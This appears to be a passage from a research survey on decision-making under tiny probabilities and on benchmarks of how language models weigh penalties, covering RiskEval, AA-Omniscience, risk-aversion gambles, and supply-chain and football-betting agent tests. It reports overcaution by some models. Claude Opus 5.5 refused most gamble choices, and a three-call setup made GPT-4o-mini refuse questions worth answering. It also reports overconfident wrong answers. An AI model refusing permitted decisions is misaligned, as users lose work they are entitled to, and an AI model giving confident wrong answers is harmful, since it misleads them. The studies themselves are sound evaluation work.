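Whether an outcome falls below the cut-off depends on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) gives the example of a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. If the top prize is $2 million, the average prize is about $1 million, but each prize has a probability below one in a million. An agent that ignored every such outcome would see no reason to play. A data breach with a one-in-100,000 chance of happening counts if the agent lists it as one event. If a more detailed analysis splits the breach into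 20 equally likely ways it could happen, each has a one-in-two-million chance, so the agent ignores them all and becomes less careful.

*A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (Cibinel, 2023) argues that the view therefore needs a procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore, and that one type of procedure brings back the fanatical verdicts. Beckstead and Thomas offer a repair called tail discounting, which they don't endorse. The agent ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores a bad outcome only if the chance of doing that badly or worse is below the cut-off, and even then the outcome can break ties. It treats very good outcomes the same way. The agent now counts the 20 kinds of breach together, however it lists them. Tail discounting is close to the opposite of CVaR, which counts only the worst cases.

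Any sharp cut-off still produces a jump. With the simple rule, an agent would pay nothing to avoid a 0.9-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion, but up to $1,100 to avoid a 1.1-in-a-million chance. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that below the cut-off, agents don't distinguish a small risk from a much smaller one, or a bad outcome from a much worse one. They also won't bet on an outcome they have excluded, so they would refuse to pay one cent for a backup against a one-in-two-million chance of losing $1 million, although it would be worth 50 cents.

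Small risks also add up. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* notes that the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, although the risk on any one drive is tiny, and suggests treating seatbelt use as a general commitment. AI agents can repeat an action far more often than people drive. If an action has a one-in-two-million chance of causing a disaster, a million independent repetitions have about a 39% chance of causing at least one. A cut-off should therefore apply to the total risk from a policy, not to each action separately.

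This bears on Monton's argument that people live only once and so can't rely on rare gains and losses to average out. Wilkinson replies that moral results depend on many people's decisions, and rare gains and losses can average out across those. If a million copies of an agent each took an independent one-in-a-billion risk of disaster every day, a disaster would happen about once every three years, and their developer should plan for it. At the odds Pascal gave the mugger, a disaster would happen about once every 27 million years. If all the copies are responding to the same claim, their risks aren't independent and don't average out.

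### Holding back has tails too

So far, the agent has had a safe option, keeping the database, but often no option is safe. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) criticizes strong versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should regulate potentially dangerous activities even without showing that significant harm is likely. He argues that the principle "leads in no direction at all" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A rule that forbids every grave risk therefore forbids every option, and it seems to give an answer only when the person applying it overlooks some of the risks. A worst-case rule such as minimax avoids this problem because it compares the worst results instead of forbidding them.

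An agent that handles security updates can face this problem. Suppose a fix has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an outage that costs $500,000. Each day without the fix carries a 0.5% chance of a break-in that costs $2 million. The agent can apply the fix now or escalate to an engineer who will answer in three days and prevent any outage.

| Option | Possible loss | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the fix now | $500,000 | $500 |
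| Escalate and wait three days | $2 million | about $29,900 |
| Refuse and leave it for 30 days | $2 million | about $279,200 |

An instruction never to risk a loss above $100,000 rules out all three options. An instruction to escalate whenever an action could cause serious damage would cost nearly $30,000 to avoid an expected loss of $500. Escalating would be right if the daily chance of a break-in were below about one in 12,000, ignoring the cost of the engineer's time.

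Staying silent can also be risky. Suppose an agent monitoring hospital reports is 98% sure that a cluster of illnesses is not an outbreak. A false alert would cost $50,000 and a missed outbreak $10 million. The cost threshold for staying silent is $10 million/$10.05 million, or about 99.5%, so the agent should send the alert. Waiting to be sure of an outbreak would mean acting on the most likely outcome when the costs favor hedging, even though it may look careful.

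*The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (Sunstein, 2005) recommends balancing costs against benefits instead. That works for the security fix, where the agent has usable estimates of both, but it doesn't help with the trillion-dollar message, because the agent obeyed that message as a result of an expected-cost calculation.

### Practical limits

One practical limit on caution is to require evidence of how a disaster would happen, not just a claim that it could. The database agent can check whether the database connects to a payment network and give the message no weight if it finds no connection. This makes it much harder for someone to steer the agent just by naming a larger loss. The requirement is also consistent with the point in Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* that people may know probabilities only to limited precision. For example,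 1,000 harmless deletions can't show whether the risk is one in a million or one in a billion, since even a risk of 0.3% would leave a 5% chance of seeing no harm.

The drawback is that the agent ignores real disasters with unknown causes, like the unexpectedly large Castle Bravo explosion. Kosonen describes a related proposal, in which an agent rules out whatever it knows to be false and then maximizes expected utility. This works against a mugger only if the agent really knows that the mugger's claim is false.

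The agent can also compare the tails of all its options. For every baseless story in which deleting the database causes a disaster, there may be an equally baseless one in which keeping it does, perhaps because a thief uses it to attack the same network. If the two are equally likely, they cancel out, but even a tiny difference in probability matters when the stakes are huge. If the agent gives one story a probability of 1.1 in a billion and the other 1.0 in a billion, their expected costs differ by $100 when $1 trillion is at stake, and by $100,000 when $1 quadrillion is. Comparing tails works well when the agent has evidence about each of them, as with the security fix. Without evidence, a meaningless difference between two guesses can override a sound decision about ordinary costs.

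A developer who uses a robust rule can limit the set of rival models, so that the agent doesn't prepare for every forecast someone might invent. Limiting how far a probability can rise isn't enough by itself. CVaR over the worst 10% of cases lets a one-in-a-billion chance rise only tenfold, but for a $1 trillion loss that still gives a score of $10,000. A small data set also can't reliably show how likely a rare disaster is. With 50 past cases, a test to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-1,000 risk picks the wrong one about 48% of the time. The developer therefore has to use judgement to decide which disasters to include in the models, and the agent loses protection against any that are left out.

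A budget for protection limits how much false alarms can cost. Suppose a company lets its agent spend up to $1,000 a year guarding against disasters whose probabilities the agent can't support with evidence. Messages warning of trillion-dollar losses could then lead the agent to keep one database at a cost of $600, but not a second at the same cost. The limit has to cover all the agent's decisions together, because with a limit of $20 per decision, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day could spend $20,000 a day.

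The drawback is that the budget may not cover every serious risk. At $15 each, $1,000 pays for 66 backups and leaves the 67th database unprotected, even if it is the most important one. The agent should rank protections by how much harm they prevent per dollar, and ask its principal for more money when a worthwhile one doesn't fit. The budget also shouldn't apply to risks the agent can estimate well. If there is good evidence of a 1% chance of losing $1 million, removing that risk is worth up to $10,000 to a risk-neutral principal, and a $1,000 limit would stop the agent from buying protection that is worth its price.

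## Tests of whether AI models change single decisions when penalties change

As the penalty for mistakes rises, an agent should need more confidence before it acts. Researchers can test whether language models do this by giving them the same decisions at several penalties. The results so far conflict. In one study, models answered nearly every question even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 times the reward for a right one. In another, the strongest model changed its decisions roughly as the penalties required.

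### Answering whatever the penalty

In RiskEval, a test by Wang and colleagues, a model gains 1 point for a right answer, loses λ points for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining. They varied λ from 0 to 100. The usual threshold for answering is λ/(1 + λ), so a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure when λ is 1, 90.9% sure when λ is 10 and 99% sure when λ is 100.

The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, expert knowledge in many fields), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The test covered ten models, most of them small or fast models from 2025, such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The models were given only 128 HLE questions at each penalty.

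The models almost never abstained. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty, which is correct because a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. But they didn't use that confidence to decide whether to answer.

Wang and colleagues measure this failure in two ways. Policy consistency is the share of a model's decisions that match the threshold rule, given the model's own stated confidence. Normalized regret is the gap between the confidence and the threshold when a decision breaks the rule, and zero when it doesn't. Suppose the penalty is 9, so the threshold is 90%, and a model answers when it is 70% sure. Its normalized regret is 0.2, and if its confidence is accurate, it loses 2 points on average by answering.

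They also calculated what each model would have scored if a program had applied the rule to its stated confidence. The figures below cover six of the models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are points divided by 1 + λ, so abstaining on every question scores 0 and getting every question wrong scores close to −1.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Actual score | Score with the rule |
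|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | about 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Across all ten models, the rule would have raised the average score from −0.73 to −0.19. But none would have scored above zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. The models were overconfident on HLE, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 47 to 85 percentage points, and the rule can't help a model that is 99.5% sure of a wrong answer. On GPQA Diamond, Gemini 3 Flash's gap was only about 7 points, and the rule would have raised the model's score at high penalties from −0.06 to slightly above zero.

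The rule can also lower a model's score when the model is underconfident. GPT-5-nano answered about 97% of GSM8K questions correctly but gave an average confidence of 81%. Applying the rule would have made it abstain on many questions it was getting right, lowering its score slightly.

A model can do well on policy consistency or normalized regret without stating accurate confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest policy consistency on HLE largely because its stated confidence was so high that, under the rule, it should often answer. Qwen3-Next had the lowest normalized regret, 0.025, because its stated confidence was usually close to the threshold, but it still scored −0.79. Testers should therefore look at the points a model earns as well as its consistency.

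Some of the reluctance to abstain may come from the prompt. It explains the scoring and then includes the instruction "Provide your best answer in your own words", with no mention that the aim is to maximize the score. Instructing models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, in a second version, made almost no difference, so the wording of the first prompt is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

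### Arithmetic that models don't use

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) had already posed the same problem to older models, using four-option multiple-choice questions. Their prompt told the model to score as high as possible. In the most extreme version, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so a model could never gain by answering. On GPQA, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro still refused only 6% to 42% of the questions. When wrong answers carried no penalty, they refused 1% or 2%, although they should have answered everything. Refusals therefore rose with the penalty, but by only about five percentage points for two of the three models.

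Wu and colleagues then kept the points the same but replaced the question with a choice of whether to open one of four identical boxes, only one of which held a prize. In the extreme version, the same three models refused to open a box 93% to 99% of the time.

For a later version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, the researchers read 100 responses from each task and found that the models had calculated an expected value in 95 responses to the box problems but only 4 to the exam questions. The calculations in those 4 were all correct. In one of the other responses, the model argued against answering at 95% confidence, when a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8. The model was over-hedging, because the confidence threshold for answering was 88.9% and answering would have earned 0.55 points on average.

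Splitting the task into three calls helped considerably. The first call asked for an answer, the second for the model's confidence in it, and the third for a decision based on both. With a penalty of 8, the average GPQA score of six models rose from −3.47 to −1.31, on a scale where refusing every question scores 0. On MMLU, a broad and easier set of exam questions, it rose from −0.36 to 0.01. Two reasoning models also improved on GPQA, with o3-mini rising from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.41 to −0.23. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt brought no consistent gain. The second call worked better when it included only the chosen letter, without the model's reasoning, because models became more overconfident when shown their own reasoning.

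The separate calls hurt performance when penalties were low. If a right answer earns 8 points and a wrong one loses 1, even a random guess is worth making. But GPT-4o-mini refused to answer so often in the three-call version that its GPQA score fell from 0.32 to 0.14. A developer who adds a step to make an agent more cautious should check that it doesn't also make the agent cautious when penalties are low.

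### Guessing by the newest models

Much stronger models have since appeared, and some of them still guess often. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The main score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, with no penalty for declining, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that at the test's launch in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

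The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it didn't answer correctly. In late October 2026 the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In November the firm put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Older figures aren't comparable, because in October the firm removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones.

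A low rate doesn't by itself mean good judgement, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Claude Fable 5.1 was close to the top of the main ranking, with 67% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 43. This implies that it answered about 24% of questions incorrectly, or nearly three-quarters of those it didn't get right.

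When a wrong answer loses one point, that much guessing does little damage to the score. If it lost nine, Fable 5.1's 67 right and 24 wrong answers per 100 questions would score 67 − 24 × 9 = −149 points. A hypothetical model that got 40 right and 2 wrong, and declined the rest, would score 22. But Fable 5.1 might decline far more often if it knew that the penalty was nine points. Because the test uses only one penalty, it measures how much models guess but not whether they would adapt to a different penalty.

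### Deciding about outside events

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models to make decisions about events in the world rather than about their own answers. The models received 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, they decided whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read part of a Werewolf game, in which players try to find the werewolves hidden among them, and decided whether to vote a player out. In the third, they predicted which of two versions of a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result.

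Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, and 13 asked for a decision. Twelve of the decisions combined four thresholds with three ways of describing them. For a kidney patient and a threshold of 5%, the descriptions were:

- Cut-off: screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least 5%.
- Error costs: missing the disease costs 19 times as much as screening a healthy patient.
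- Bet: accepting gains 19 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.

A risk-neutral agent would treat all three the same way. The four cost ratios were 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. At the lowest threshold, the agent should skip the screening only if it is more than 95% sure the patient is healthy. The ordering agent needs almost the same confidence before it cuts its order.

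Because a single stated probability can be noisy, Smolin and Wilder estimated a belief, z, for each case from the model's responses to many prompts. For each kind of decision, they then fitted the formula:

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z)

The model's effective threshold is the belief at which it is equally likely to act or not, where the log-odds of z equal −α/β. The model switches sharply at that point if β is large, but its decisions follow its beliefs only loosely if β is small.

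Smolin and Wilder plot these thresholds for three models. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the thresholds in its instructions, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B. The weaker models' thresholds also changed with how the decision was described. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described another way. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could justify this, though a risk-averse model should be just as cautious when the same stakes are described as error costs.

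For the most capable of the nine models, beliefs inferred from one group of prompts predicted responses to the other prompts well. When two cases had different results, the predictions ranked them correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. For the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90% of that predictive power, so asking a strong model for its forecast is a reasonable way to learn which belief it will act on.

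These results are encouraging but incomplete. The chart of thresholds covers only three models, and Smolin and Wilder don't calculate the total penalty for the remaining errors. They also made missing the event the worse mistake in every version, so a model could pass without showing that it would hold back if false alarms were worse. A tester could check this by swapping the two penalties.

### Gambles with known odds

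Mikaelson and colleagues, working for the research organization Rethink Priorities, told models the odds, so the models didn't have to forecast them. The models chose between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely results. In the basic version, the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, and the sure amount ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. The test uses whole tokens, and a model that always picks the higher expected value gambles over a sure 9 but takes a sure 10, so its switching point is about 9.5.

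OpenAI's full-size models have moved towards that point, from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Newer models were also more stable, meaning that their switching points varied less between runs and when the prompt changed in irrelevant ways. Claude Opus 5 had a spread of 0.312 between runs, compared with 0.034 or less for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Showing the sure amounts together rather than one at a time changed Opus 5's switching point by 1.46 tokens but did not affect the other three models. At one point the paper calls Opus 5 "substantially more stable" than the others, but its own figures show that Opus 5 was less stable.

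With money, the same models became more cautious as the stakes grew. Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles with average values from $10 to $10 million, where the two results were 50% below and 50% above the average. This is roughly how much of the average each model would give up to avoid the gamble:

| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
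| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

At 15%, a model would accept a sure $8.5 million instead of an equal chance of $5 million or $15 million, which averages $10 million. Two weaker models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every level. The extra caution may copy a pattern in human choices or come from safety training, and the researchers don't know which. Either way, a principal who tries out an agent with $1,000 can't assume it will take the same proportional risks with a retirement fund.

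Some models were also more cautious with other people's tokens than with their own. Kimi K3 switched at 7.76 tokens when choosing for a person and at 9.60 when choosing for itself. Opus 5 switched at 7.98 and 9.10, respectively, while GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.5 no matter whom it was choosing for.

Better arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the shift towards risk neutrality. Mikaelson and colleagues had two other models classify the reasoning in 13,538 responses that didn't choose the option with the highest expected value. In these responses, most of the older models usually calculated the expected values and rarely got them wrong, but then chose a different option because of details in the scenario. Newer models more often ignored the scenario. Among sampled GPT responses that chose the higher expected value, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from 35% for the older model to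 93% for the newer one.

Treating a choice as a plain calculation works only if the numbers in the prompt include every cost. In one scenario, a manager of teachers' pensions chooses between a fund with a known return and one that will return either 12% or 2% a year. Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 6% over the risky fund, which averaged 7%. Its stated reason was that a shortfall could mean cuts for retired teachers who have no time to recover, while a surplus would benefit them much less. The prompt gave no number for this asymmetric cost. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk-averse in this scenario, but they treated the choice as a plain calculation in nearly all the others.

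The newest model in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to choose so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. It refused every time it had to choose tokens for itself, and 69% of the time when choosing them for a person. Opus 5 refused none of 17,750 calls. The paper's later suggestion that the wording triggered Opus 5.5's refusals is more convincing than its introduction's description of them as extreme risk aversion. In a scenario about the model's own autonomy, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when it described the sure option first. The order doesn't affect the risk, and a risk-averse model could have taken the sure option instead of refusing.

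All the gambles in this study had even odds, so the results provide little evidence about how a model would treat a 1% chance of a large loss, where the decision rules for hedging disagree most. The choices were also hypothetical, and a model that maximizes expected value in them might not do so when it has to carry out the decision.

### Why the results differ

GPT-5.6 Terra came close to following the costs, while the models in RiskEval hardly responded to them. One possible reason is that Terra is newer and stronger. Smolin and Wilder's results support this explanation, since the more capable models they plotted followed instructions better. The high guessing rates of some current models don't contradict it, because those models faced a penalty of only one point.

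The other possible reason is that the tasks differed. RiskEval's models had to solve a problem, judge their own solution and then consider withholding it. Smolin and Wilder's models had to judge an outside event and choose between two ordinary actions, neither of which was declining to answer. The box experiment is the best evidence that this matters, because the same models with the same penalties went from refusing 6–42% of the time to 93–99%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's results also fit, since the models in their escalation tests had to judge their own predictions, and the models' confidence didn't reliably predict their caution. But the box problem also made the odds obvious, so it can't show whether models struggle specifically with doubting their own answers or with combining any uncertain estimate with a penalty.

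The size of the penalties explains less of the difference in results. A cost ratio of 19 in the kidney cases requires the same 95% confidence as a penalty of 19 in RiskEval, and the models tested in RiskEval were already failing at a penalty of 10. Wording may matter more. One of Smolin and Wilder's three descriptions states the threshold, while RiskEval's never do, but GPT-5.6 Terra also did well when it had to work out the threshold from the costs.

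Both the model and the task probably contribute, and the published results can't separate their effects. DeepSeek V3.2 was tested in both studies, so its results could have helped separate them. Its decisions matched the rule only 18% of the time on HLE at high penalties, but it isn't among the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plot. A direct test would run GPT-5.6 Terra on the RiskEval questions twice at the same penalties, first answering them itself and then deciding whether to submit or withhold another model's answers. If it withheld doubtful answers only when they came from the other model, the task would be the main cause. If it withheld them in both cases, the use of newer models would explain most of the difference.

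## Tests of AI agents on long tasks with uneven costs

An agent that runs a business for months has to estimate the odds itself and often act weeks before it learns whether it was right. In the test that examines this most closely, agents noticed most problems within a week, but some then spent too little on protection and others spent more than the problems would have cost them.

### A reference policy with the same information

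In the import business simulated by Deb and Krishnan, six things can happen that the agent can't observe directly: demand shifts, the supplier fails, freight rates jump, the port gets congested, product quality drops, or the canal closes. Each week the agent sees only symptoms, such as how many days ships are waiting for a berth. Some symptoms are misleading. The supplier's scorecard is always one grade too high, and a false alarm at the canal looks exactly like the first week of a real closure. The agent then decides what to order and whether to pay for protection, such as flying units in or inspecting a delivery. The costs are the same $20 and $1 as in the ordering example, and the $1 also applies to units in transit.

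An agent's total cost doesn't show why it did badly, so Deb and Krishnan compare it with two programs that face the same events. The first is a simple rule that ignores every symptom. Each week it orders enough to bring stock plus incoming orders up to about 93 units, enough for four weeks of ordinary demand and a buffer of about 13. The newsvendor formula sets the buffer, so even this rule hedges against ordinary swings in demand.

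The second program, called an oracle, receives only the weekly report that the agent also receives. It updates its probabilities for each hidden problem, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the action with the lowest average cost. Earlier tests often compared agents with reference policies that had extra information, so an agent could fall short just because it lacked that information.

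The skill score places the agent between the two programs:

skill = (simple rule's cost − agent's cost) / (simple rule's cost − oracle's cost)

An agent that matches the oracle scores 1, and one that matches the simple rule scores 0. A negative score means the agent would have saved money by ignoring the symptoms. In one 26-week history (seed 1), the simple rule cost $9,101, the oracle $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. The agent saved $562 out of a possible $2,169, for a score of 0.26.

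The oracle has an advantage because it is given the true probabilities that each problem will start, continue or end, while the agents get only a description in words. For example, the oracle is given the 85% chance that congestion at the port will last another week. Some of an agent's shortfall may therefore come from a worse forecast rather than poor use of a good one. The oracle isn't perfect, though, and agents beat it in 33 of 196 scored runs.

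### Noticing trouble and still losing money

Four models each ran the business through 50 different histories.

| Model | Hidden problems noticed | Average skill | Runs cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The two models with negative scores were slightly faster than the others at naming the problems they noticed. A few very expensive runs pulled DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average down, but its median score was 0.15, and it beat the simple rule more often than not. Each model went through each history only once, so the individual scores are rough, but Deb and Krishnan consider the gap of 0.85 between the best and worst averages far too large to be noise.

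They conclude that the models fail mainly in acting, not in perceiving. The evidence that the models recognize problems is good, but an agent can recognize a problem and still forecast it badly. They measured what an agent believed by having a second language model read its weekly rationale and check which problems it named. An agent that writes "the port is congested" gets full credit even if it badly misjudges how long the congestion will last.

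In histories with long port congestion, the agents ran short in 34% to 43% of the weeks in which they had correctly named a problem. Across all the histories, every model ran short more often in the bad weeks it diagnosed than in those it missed. Claude Sonnet 5 ran short in 34% of the weeks it diagnosed and 19% of those it missed, and Grok 4.5 in 24% and 12%. The agents may still have acted on their diagnoses, because the worst weeks are both easier to notice and harder to get through. A shortage can also result from a decision the agent made before the trouble started, since sea freight takes three weeks.

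Another reason shortages are a poor measure of skill is that an agent can prevent most of them by spending more on protection than the shortages would have cost. Grok 4.5 ran short least often of the four models after a correct diagnosis, but it still scored below zero.

### Too little protection and too much

Claude Sonnet 5's run on seed 1 is Deb and Krishnan's main example of doing too little. The port was congested from week 17 to week 24, and average demand rose from 20 units a week to 30 in week 20. The agent noticed the port trouble in week 16 and skipped that week's sea order, hoping conditions would improve. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks. It ordered nothing, reasoning that 104 units were already on the way and that more would add to its storage and port charges. It was out of stock for four weeks in a row, which cost $660 to $823 a week. The oracle kept placing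 modest orders, which arrived once the port had cleared.

The agent said the 104 units would last four to five weeks. At 30 units a week they would last about three and a half, and none could reach the shelf until the port cleared in week 25. The agent had made the right diagnosis but got the forecast wrong. This isn't a clear case of present-anchoring, because the agent's choice was consistent with its own forecast.

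Ordering nothing by sea in week 22 probably did little harm. A new sea order couldn't have arrived before week 25, when the 104 units landed and only about 60 units of demand remained in the simulation. Air freight bypasses the port, but the agent could fly in only 20 units a week, at $15 each, so air freight would have saved at most $100 a week. When supplies take weeks to arrive, an agent has to pay for most of its protection before it knows it will need it, and here the expensive decisions must have come before week 22.

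DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted on seed 25, where the canal closed in weeks 4 and 5. Within two weeks of correctly diagnosing the problem, the agent had fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flown units in and ordered another 80 units when 117 were already in transit. Those 197 units were almost ten weeks of normal demand. In week 6 the agent noted that the canal was reopening, but it had already committed the money. Its costs stayed between $610 and $814 a week through week 8, and it finished with a skill score of −1.45.

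A single run can't prove over-hedging, because canal closures in the simulation sometimes last many weeks, and the extra stock might have looked wise after a long one. Averages are better evidence, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average skill was −0.62 in the 11 scored histories with short, separate problems, so its responses to brief trouble usually cost more than they saved.

The same model can make both mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the simple rule in nine scored histories, and in each of them its air freight spending exceeded the amount it overspent. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so the agent was overpaying to deal with real problems, not reacting to false alarms. An instruction to be more cautious might have helped it on seed 1 but would probably have made those nine runs worse.

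GPT-5.4 used protection less. It never fixed its freight rate in 87% of the histories with a jump in rates, and never inspected a delivery in 63% of those with serious quality problems, although it named these problems in its rationales. Deb and Krishnan count this as under-response. For inspections, though, GPT-5.4 may often have been right to identify the problem and still not pay for protection. An inspection costs $40 and recovers about 70% of the defective units, which make up about 6% of a delivery when quality is at its worst. In a delivery of 25 units, it would recover about 1.05 units. Each recovered unit saves $15 in repairs and at most $20 in shortage costs, so the inspection would save at most about $37. Inspecting pays only for deliveries of more than about 27 units, even if every lost unit would cause a shortage.

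Older models also differed in how much they hedged. In one task in *AIM-Bench*, agents ordered stock over many periods without knowing how long deliveries would take. Qwen-2.5-72B held enough stock for 6.8 periods of average demand and ran out in 26% of periods. GPT-4.1 ran out about as often with 2.4 periods' worth, at roughly half the cost. DeepSeek-V3 held 1.7 periods' worth, ran out in 54% of periods and had higher costs than either. Qwen's extra stock seems to have prevented almost no shortages, perhaps because it arrived at the wrong times.

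### Betting through a football season

In the football test by Grady and colleagues, published in April 2026, an overconfident agent could lose all its money. Agents bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season at real bookmakers' odds. They wrote their own prediction programs and had to bet at least a penny on each of 120 matchdays. Five models each went through the season five times, and every model lost money on average across its runs.

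| Model | Average return | Runs that lost everything | Forecast error compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | 0 of 5 | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | 0 of 5 | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | 1 of 5 | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | 3 of 5 | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | 2 of 5 | +0.080 |

The last column compares log loss, a score that heavily penalizes a forecaster for giving a low probability to something that then happens. A positive number means the agent's probabilities were worse than those implied by the odds. Grady and colleagues think that these weak forecasts were the main cause of the losses and that poor staking often made the losses larger.

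Losses depended heavily on the size of the stakes. At fair odds, a bettor who stakes the full Kelly amount loses wealth at a rate equal to the gap in log loss. With a gap of 0.016, the bettor would lose about 1.6% per bet, or around 80% over 100 bets. GPT-5.4 placed 115 bets on average and Claude Opus 4.6 placed 202, but they lost only 8% and 11%, probably because they usually staked much less than the full Kelly amount.

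Only three of the 25 runs made money, although a gap in log loss doesn't by itself rule out a profit at small stakes. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% also made it harder to profit.

A bet by Claude Opus 4.6 on the opening day shows how a reasonable staking rule can fail with a bad forecast. Its program gave newly promoted Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions, while the odds implied 12.5%. The agent was using a quarter of the Kelly stake, which by its own forecast was about 7.9% of its money. It staked 7.7% on Burnley, who lost. If the market was right, it should have staked nothing.

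In some runs the same model recognized that a confident prediction about a promoted team was implausible but bet on it anyway, because it thought it should follow its program. Grady and colleagues may have encouraged this with their instructions. To stop agents from using remembered results, they warned that any agent that abandoned a rules-based strategy would lose its whole bankroll. An agent could still have changed its rules, for instance by moving its probabilities closer to the market's.

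Poor staking was a separate problem. In nine of the 25 runs, the agent placed its bets without a principled method for setting stakes. In seven runs, it wrote code for Kelly stakes but never used it. In one run, Kimi K2.5 had a correct function for fractional Kelly stakes but kept sending garbled commands, one of which put 98% of its remaining money on a single match. A loss like that is weak evidence of how the agent judges risk, and a hard limit on bet size would have prevented it.

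A few agents responded sensibly to evidence that their forecasts were weak. One GPT-5.4 run found that its program's log loss was 0.974, slightly worse than the market's 0.971, and cut its bets to a penny on 60% of matchdays. After a bad first day, one Claude Opus 4.6 run rebuilt its program to combine its own estimates with the bookmakers' odds, and finished the season down only 0.3%. Runs that kept updating their methods lost 11.1% on average, while runs that never did lost 70.0%. But the stronger models updated more often, so updating may explain only part of that difference.

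The task was hard but possible. A person with two years' experience of football modelling took a week to build a strategy that returned 5.1% on 39 bets. Under that person's own model, the strategy had a 38% chance of losing money, so one profitable season is weak evidence of an advantage over the market.

### Orders that barely respond to costs

Long tasks mix forecasting, planning and software errors, but a simpler experiment can show whether a model responds to costs at all. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) repeated Schweitzer and Cachon's ordering experiment with GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B, which are now very old models. As in the original, demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300, and a unit that sold for 12 francs cost either 3 (high margin) or 9 (low margin). The models ordered for 15 rounds and learned the actual demand after each one.

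| | Average order, high margin | Average order, low margin |
|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |
| People (Schweitzer and Cachon) | 177 | 134 |

When the cost of a unit tripled, GPT-4 and GPT-4o cut their orders by only about 7 units, and LLaMA-8B raised its slightly. This was expensive in the low-margin condition, where ordering 175 units every round loses about 84 francs a round on average, while ordering 75 earns about 114. In the high-margin condition, GPT-4's average order would earn only about 4% less than the best one.

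Like the human subjects, the models ordered too little in one condition and too much in the other, so their orders aren't a consistent hedge. Liu and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to anchoring on average demand, which was about 150. That doesn't quite fit the low-margin results, where all three models ordered more than 150. A model that started from 150 and moved only part of the way towards 75 would have ordered between the two. GPT-4 and GPT-4o behaved more as if they ordered somewhat more than average demand whatever the costs were.

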